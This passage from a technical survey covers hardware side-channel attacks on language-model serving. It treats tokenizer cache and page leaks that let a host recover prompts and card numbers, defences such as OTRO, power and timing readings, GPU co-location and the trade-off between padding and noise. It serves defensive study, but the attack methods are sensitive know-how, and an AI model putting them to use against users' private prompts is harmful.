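The tokenizer breaks the text into pieces and looks each one up in a table. In llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, a formula assigns each piece to one of several thousand short lists. The program checks the entries in that list one by one until it finds the piece, so the last entry it touches is usually the right token. Since the formula and the vocabulary are public, a host that knows where each entry is stored can work out which token the program found.

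The host first has to locate the entries in the VM's memory. It sends prompts that repeat one token and looks for a page whose use doubles when the number of repetitions doubles. The entries for Llama 3.2's 128,256 tokens occupy 2,175 pages, and finding them all took about six hours. The map of these pages stays valid until the program restarts. The host must be able to send prompts to the service, which is easy with a public chatbot but may not be with a company's internal one.

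After that, one trace is enough to recover a prompt. The researchers tested 500 questions from a public collection and 500 invented customer profiles on small versions of two models.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between recovered and original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Profiles with the exact Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |
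| Profiles with the exact card number, expiry date and security code | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Average time to tokenize a question during the attack | 62 ms | 346 ms |

The similarity score is 1 − e/m, where e is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other and m is the length of the longer text.

The profiles are a more convincing test than the questions. The raw output contains extra text because the tokenizer looks up many fragments that aren't in the final result. Hornetz and colleagues had GPT-5 nano extract the questions from this output, and a language model may correct errors by guessing. They searched the raw output directly for the profiles, which contain random card numbers that can't be guessed.

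The victim was a purpose-built program that ran llama.cpp in a VM with one processor core and no GPU. Running the model on a GPU shouldn't matter, since the attack ends before the model starts. A busy server is a harder target because it may tokenize several users' prompts on different cores at once, and the paper doesn't test that case. The attack as described also fails if the vocabulary is private, though most companies build on public models and keep those models' vocabularies.

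The model's answers may be vulnerable too. To turn tokens back into text, llama.cpp reads an array with 40 bytes per token, so the cache lines it touches could identify the token. Hornetz and colleagues expect this attack to work but didn't test it.

Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. On the project's website, they describe the leak as a known limitation, because Intel's threat model excludes side channels of this kind. Their specific methods work only on Intel processors, but researchers have also demonstrated cache and page attacks on AMD's confidential VMs.

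Intel could close the page channel by letting customers switch off page blocking, which many VMs don't need. Closing the cache channel would require a hardware change. Until then, software inside the VM could watch for unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Hiding the tokenizer's lookups

The defence they did test stores the vocabulary in a data structure that makes all lookups look the same to an observer. This made each lookup 53 to 369 times slower, which they considered acceptable for short prompts because a lookup still takes only microseconds.

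Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *OTRO*. When they added a similar defence to the widely used Hugging Face tokenizer, the wait for the first token of the answer became 3.1 times as long on average. Their own design is much faster.

OTRO is a form of oblivious RAM, a way of arranging memory so that the pattern of accesses doesn't depend on what the program reads. It stores the tokenizer's tables in a secret, shuffled order. Each lookup first scans a small store of recently used entries from beginning to end. OTRO then reads the entry from the shuffled table, or a dummy entry if the scan already found the right one, so an observer sees the same thing in both cases. After a fixed number of lookups, 16,000 for two of the models, OTRO has to reshuffle the table, which is slow.

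OTRO avoids this delay by keeping 26 to 40 copies of the tables, each in a different order. The tables' contents never change, so OTRO can read from one copy while it reshuffles others. It also splits a long prompt into parts and tokenizes each part while the GPU processes the one before it.

Lee and colleagues tested OTRO in an Intel TDX VM with an H100 in CC mode. The table shows how the wait for the first token changed.

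| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000-word prompt | 1.8–2.1 times as long across the three models | Same range | Same range |
| 100,000-word prompt | 2.4% shorter | 2.4% shorter | 4.1% shorter |
| Extra memory | 1.6 GB | 1.2 GB | 2.4 GB |

The wait became shorter for very long prompts because OTRO overlaps tokenization with the GPU's work and the unprotected server in the comparison didn't. An unprotected server could do the same, so the protection still adds some overhead. Most chat messages are much shorter than 2,000 words, so they fall in the range where OTRO does worst. The absolute delay there is small, since the first token arrived after about 260 ms.

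The design worked less well for Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model that processes prompts too quickly for the reshuffling to keep up. Its wait was 1.4 to 1.9 times as long for prompts above 16,000 words. On a busy server running Llama, total throughput stayed within 2% of the unprotected version. OTRO also protects the conversion of answers back into text, and this protection added less than 1% to the time per token.

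The host can still see how long a prompt is. Lee and colleagues measured how much this reveals using a list of 20,000 real prompts. Identifying a prompt picked at random from the list takes log₂ 20,000, or 14.29 bits. Its length in bytes provides 8.75 of them, which leaves the equivalent of about 46 equally likely prompts. The number of lookups would provide another 3.94 bits and leave about three prompts, but adding dummy lookups reduces that extra leak to 0.01 bits.

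The proof behind the security argument doesn't cover everything the tokenizer does. The code that joins characters into tokens still uses ordinary memory for each word. Lee and colleagues say that this reveals at most the word's length and its number of tokens, which they consider already known from the length of the prompt. That seems too optimistic, because a host that could observe every word's length could rule out most prompts of the same total length.

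It is also uncertain how well the original attack works on the Hugging Face tokenizer, which arranges its table differently each time it starts. Hornetz and colleagues say that a secret, random arrangement would make their attack harder, though not impossible. Lee and colleagues argue that a host can still find the entries by sending its own prompts, as it does with llama.cpp. This is plausible because the arrangement stays fixed while the server runs, but they base the argument on the earlier attack and don't demonstrate a new one.

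### Power and clock readings

There seem to be no published measurements of which power and clock readings a host or management controller can get from a GPU in CC mode, or of what those readings reveal about a model.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test when they tried to read every register address that an H100 exposes to the host. In CC mode, 1,042 of about 4.2 million addresses still returned a nonzero value. NVIDIA doesn't document most of these registers, so some could contain sensor readings. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them but don't report testing whether the values change when the GPU is working.

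In CC mode, the GPU's power draw still depends on its workload. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a B200 in CC mode drew 545 W with 16 simultaneous requests, 672 W with 32 and 712 W with 64. Without CC mode, it drew 577, 686 and 728 W. Anyone who can read the card's power draw could therefore estimate how busy the service is. An operator can also measure the whole server's electricity use from outside, whatever the GPU reports, although the other components would add noise to the measurement.

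Identifying a model from such readings would be harder. *Energon* did it on an ordinary GPU, but no one appears to have repeated the experiment from the host of a confidential VM.

According to Asad and Grunseid, NVIDIA restricts CUDA's event timers in CC mode to prevent timing side channels. The restriction applies only to the customer's software, so the host can still use its own clock.

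## How well do the attacks and the defences hold up in production?

Researchers tested most of these attacks on machines that had less background activity than a commercial server and were more familiar to the attacker. Accuracy often dropped sharply when they changed one of these conditions. Language models are also harder to attack in production because a busy service processes many requests at once.

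### What happens when the test conditions change

| Attack | What changed | Original result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PAGE404*, 20 language models | Another company's machine, with different software | 93.7% (F1) | 72% (accuracy) |
| Anwar and colleagues, random forest | A different GPU model | 100% | 42.5–45.3% |
| Kim and colleagues, 20 image networks | Background load that differed from the load in training | 95.75% (F1, no load) | 50.16% (F1, worst case) |
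| Ding and colleagues, experts used per token | Three competing workloads | 94.3% | About 68% |
| Fu and colleagues, two approval rules | Longer pauses between probes, which slow the victim less | 93.75% | 62.5% |
| Song and colleagues, answer length | The model decided when to stop | 0.99 (rank correlation) | 0.71–0.80 |

The two *PAGE404* figures come from different classifiers, so the gap between them is only a rough guide.

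Hardware mismatch is probably the easiest of these problems to avoid, because an attacker who already shares the victim's GPU can record training traces on it, as Fu and colleagues did. The attacker has much less control over the victim's software and the other tenants' workloads.

The attacks that identify a model were also tested with a list of candidates that included the right answer. Even a spy that correctly identifies the architecture may not learn whether the victim runs the public weights or a private version. Fine-tuning a published model changes the weights but usually not the layers, so the GPU runs the same kernels and the trace looks much the same.

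The accuracy of Song and colleagues' memory probe did not rise or fall steadily with model size. They scored how well it distinguished half-second periods of activity from idle ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.73 for a model with 0.5 billion weights, 0.89 to 0.98 for one with 1.5 billion, and 0.53 for one with 7 billion. The largest model kept so much of its data in main memory that it needed about 1.3 seconds per token, and its traffic was too sparse to detect.

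Other customers can't share a GPU with the very largest models, because the operator has to give these models whole servers. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 GB at one byte each, more than the 640 GB of GPU memory in a server with eight 80 GB GPUs.

### Batches, fused kernels and CUDA graphs

Most of the length measurements used one request at a time, but production servers such as vLLM use continuous batching. *OrigaMI* (2026), a paper on a system for serving language models, explains that the software assembles a new batch for every pass through the model, mixing new prompts with answers in progress. One pass might contain 31 answer tokens and 225 tokens of a new prompt, which the GPU processes together as 256 rows of numbers. Gu and colleagues measured answer lengths by separating prefill from decode, which a spy can no longer do when the two are mixed in this way.

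The end of an answer also becomes hard to detect when a GPU serves many users at once. With a single user, the GPU goes idle when the answer ends. But if a model has 16 GB of weights and a KV cache of 144 KiB per token, and 32 users each have 1,000 tokens in the cache, the GPU reads about 20.7 GB per decode step. When one answer ends, this falls by only 0.15 GB, or 0.7%, and a waiting request may take its place immediately.

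Few direct measurements of this effect exist. When Song and colleagues ran two requests at a time, their detector found only two periods of activity in a series of 60 requests. They also sent randomly timed requests to up to four servers that moved their caches to main memory. Data flowed 68% of the time with four servers, compared with 6% with one. The detector still did no better than chance, probably because total traffic was only about 0.85 GB per second.

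Fused kernels remove other clues. A simple attention layer writes a score for every pair of tokens to GPU memory. For a 4,000-token prompt, that is 16 million scores per attention head, or 32 MB at two bytes each. FlashAttention, a fused kernel, computes the same result in small tiles without writing the scores to GPU memory. An attacker who measures memory traffic loses this signal, although a longer prompt still takes longer to process.

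With CUDA graphs, the server records all the kernels of a pass in advance, and the CPU starts them with a single launch. *Foundry* (2026), a paper on starting such servers faster, describes this as the de facto way to speed up language models, because decode consists of many short kernels that the CPU would otherwise launch one by one. Servers record graphs for a fixed set of batch sizes and pad smaller batches to the next size up. If the sizes are 8 and 16, a server runs the same kernels for any batch of 9 to 16 requests.

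Asad and Grunseid indirectly measured how few launches remain when a decode step is recorded as a graph. In CC mode, each launch took about 12 microseconds longer. A synthetic decode step with about 181 separate launches took 3.7 ms longer in CC mode. When they recorded the same step as a graph, the difference was 0.09 ms, about what seven launches would add. An observer who counts launches might then see each decode step but not the layers inside it. With one request at a time, counting the steps would still reveal the length of the answer.

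It is unclear whether graphs also hide the memory barriers that *Behind Bars* exploits. The GPU still runs every kernel in the graph, and no published test seems to show whether each one triggers a barrier. The spy also gets fewer measurements per token when the victim runs faster. GPT-Neo took nearly 60 ms per token in that study, which allowed about 300 measurements, but at 2 ms per token the spy would get 10. An H100 can read GPT-Neo's 2.6 GB of weights in about a millisecond, so the GPU must have spent most of its time waiting, probably for the CPU to launch the next kernel.

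A server must also record its graphs before using them. According to *Foundry*, it usually runs the model several times before recording to complete one-time setup. A spy present at start-up may therefore still see individual launches and the loading of the weights.

### What a 95.5% detector would find in real traffic

Song and colleagues' best refusal detector had a balanced accuracy of 95.5% on 44 prompts, 22 refused and 22 answered. Refusals are probably much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose a model refuses 2% of 10,000 prompts, and the detector is right 95.5% of the time on both refusals and answers. It would correctly flag 191 refusals but also wrongly flag 441 answers, so about 70% of its flags would be wrong.

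| | Prompts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 200 | 191 |
| Answered | 9,800 | 441 |
| Total | 10,000 | 632 |

Only 191 of the 632 alarms (30%) are correct. For 90% to be correct, the detector could raise only about 21 false alarms, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 4.5% to 0.2%.

The 30% is uncertain because the test used few prompts and the detector made only about two mistakes. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 15%, and the share of correct alarms would fall from 67% to 10% across that range.

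An attacker who wants only the overall refusal rate can do better. If the error rates are known, the attacker can correct for them:

(0.0632 − 0.045) / (0.955 − 0.045) = 0.02.

An attacker who corrects for the detector's error rates could estimate that a service refuses about 2% of its prompts, even though most of the detector's individual alarms are wrong. But this correction fails if the error rates are different on the victim's traffic, and a small change in the false-alarm rate would hide a 2% refusal rate.

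### How often do strangers share a GPU?

Several clouds sell parts of GPUs. AWS offers half, a quarter or an eighth of a card, with as little as 3 GB of memory, according to its *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025). Most other instances in the same family still get whole GPUs in passthrough mode, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 G6 Instances*. In *Choose the right size for your workload*, Microsoft Azure advertises partitions of the A10, the GPU whose TLBs Jin and colleagues attacked. Google Cloud has introduced fractions of NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, using vGPU. The Next Platform's *Fractional GPUs Empower New Wave Of Accelerated Software Development* reports that Vultr's cheapest GPU instances share a card with 9 or 19 others, while Vultr's larger fractions use MIG.

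The smallest of these products suit graphics and small models. AWS's 3 GB would hold at most 1.5 billion two-byte weights, which would leave no room for a KV cache. The small models in the laboratory tests are therefore fairly realistic for a shared GPU, though they don't represent the big chatbots.

A lot of GPU sharing also happens within a single company. NVIDIA promotes its Run:ai software to businesses for running several of their own language models on fractions of GPUs. A spy there would have to be an insider or a compromised program. Cloud companies don't seem to publish how often unrelated customers share a GPU.

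### Landing beside a chosen victim

Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bit of a Close Talker* that most side-channel research assumes the attacker's program is already running on the same server as the victim's. To get there, an attacker has to learn how the cloud assigns programs to servers, launch programs accordingly, and check whether one of them shares a server with the victim.

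Researchers placed programs from different accounts on the same server in Azure Functions, a service that runs short programs on demand. They first ran test programs to learn how the scheduler assigns programs to servers. For example, some schedulers put programs that need the same software package on the same server, so an attacker who knows which packages the victim uses can request them too. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) had already found it "surprisingly simple and cheap" to share a server with a target on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

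Both studies concern ordinary servers, and no one seems to have published a similar study of GPU fractions. For a rough estimate, suppose a region has 1,000 shared cards and the attacker rents a slice on 50 of them. If the cloud assigns customers at random, the attacker has a 5% chance of sharing a card with a victim who uses only one. After 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64%. If the victim uses 20 cards, the chance is about the same on the first attempt. Each attempt costs money, and the attacker still has to recognise the victim among the other customers.

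### Comparing the general defences

| Defence | What it does | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive GPUs | Keeps strangers' programs off the GPU | Fu and colleagues' probe detected nothing from a second GPU | Unused capacity |
| Restricted or coarser readings | Hides counters, memory use or power | Rounding free memory nearly stopped the 2018 website attack | Customers lose tuning tools |
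| Padding | Makes different inputs cause the same activity | Reduced attackers to about chance in two studies | Up to twice the activity in one test |
| Random noise | Hides small differences | Averaging can remove it | Extra time or power |
| Separation on demand | Divides the hardware when programs compete | Research designs | Slower programs while it is active |
| Obfuscated networks | Changes the layers a spy sees | Tests on image networks | About 2% more time in one test |
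| Spy detection | Looks for unusual activity | Can miss spies that barely use the hardware | Monitoring, and false alarms |

Exclusive GPUs remove the most channels and don't require the operator to anticipate the next attack. But a customer who needs an eighth of a GPU has to pay for all of it. Dedicated ordinary servers are expensive too. Shao and colleagues found that the cheapest ones from AWS and Azure cost $323 and $444 a month, over ten times as much as running the same work on a shared service. A customer who also wants protection from the operator can use CC mode, which reduces the throughput of a well-configured B200 server by about 1–3%, according to Asad and Grunseid.

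Restricting readings takes little effort, but a restriction in the driver works only if the customer can't replace the driver. Kim and colleagues note that *Leaky DNN* got around NVIDIA's counter restriction by installing an older driver in a VM. Timing is even harder to restrict, because a spy denied access to one clock can often use another.

### Why padding works better than noise

Noise makes each reading less reliable but doesn't change the average difference between readings for different secrets. Suppose the average readings for two secrets differ by 1 unit, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A spy who takes one reading and picks the closer average is right 54% of the time. Averaging n independent readings divides the noise by √n, so the spy is right 84% of the time with 100 readings and 99.9% with 1,000. If a defender doubles the noise, the spy can get the same accuracy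 by taking four times as many readings.

Fu and colleagues tested an attack with and without a defence. They recorded which experts a language model used after an instruction to ask for confirmation and after a neutral instruction of the same length. They then replayed the patterns on a programmable chip and measured its power with a probe. They identified the instruction 76.9% of the time from a single request and 87.5% of the time when they averaged five. When they padded the activity so that every interval looked the same, accuracy fell to 50.8% with one request and 52.8% with five, so averaging no longer helped. The padding increased the chip's active cycles by 108% and a rough measure of its energy use by about 69%.

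Noise can still protect something that happens only once, such as a single private question, because the spy can't repeat the measurement. It also works better when the spy can't average it out, as with the shifting background load in Kim and colleagues' experiment. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) describes random scheduling and noisy timers as ways to make attacks harder.

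Partial padding hides less than full padding but takes less computation. If a service's answers average 300 tokens and never exceed 1,000, padding them all to the maximum more than triples the decode work. Rounding each answer up to a multiple of 100 adds about 50 tokens, or 17%, and leaves ten possible lengths, which reveal at most 3.3 bits. The GPU has to compute the padding tokens, because adding blank text to the reply wouldn't change the GPU's activity.

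### Separating tenants, disguising networks and detecting spies

An operator can also separate tenants only when they seem to be interfering with each other. GPUGuard, published by Xu and colleagues in 2019, looks for suspicious competition between programs and then moves them to separate parts of the GPU. *Spy in the GPU-box* suggests the same approach for servers with several GPUs, using performance counters to monitor NVLink and cache traffic. Shao and colleagues' Double-Dip scheduler instead acts when the cloud chooses a server, and aims for "soft" isolation between users without giving each one a dedicated machine.

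NeurObfuscator, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, disguises the network instead. It splits, widens and fuses layers in ways that change the trace but not the network's output. In one test, the disguised version of an image network ran only about 2% slower. This defence is promising for a private architecture, because the attacker has no matching example to train on. It would protect a published model less if the attacker could run the same tool and record traces of the disguised versions.

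Spies that disturb their victims are the easiest to detect. In Fu and colleagues' first quantised test, continuous probing made the agent 4.7 times slower, which an operator would almost certainly notice. By contrast, a model that Song and colleagues attacked produced 3.06 tokens per second with or without the spy. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, most detectors look for unusual cache misses and similar events. Kim and colleagues argue that such a detector would probably miss their spy, because its empty loop causes very few of these events. The spy's constant stream of short kernels of equal length might be a better clue.

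*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses side channels as a defence. It compares a kernel's counter readings with a trusted recording and raises an alarm if they differ. In controlled tests it detected memory corruption, Rowhammer and deliberate slowdowns with up to 100% success, but these attacks all alter the victim's execution, and an attacker who only spies may not. The software version also needs the performance counters, which operators often disable. The researchers therefore designed a version with its own monitoring hardware. It slows programs by 4.6% on average, but the hardware would have to be built into future GPUs.
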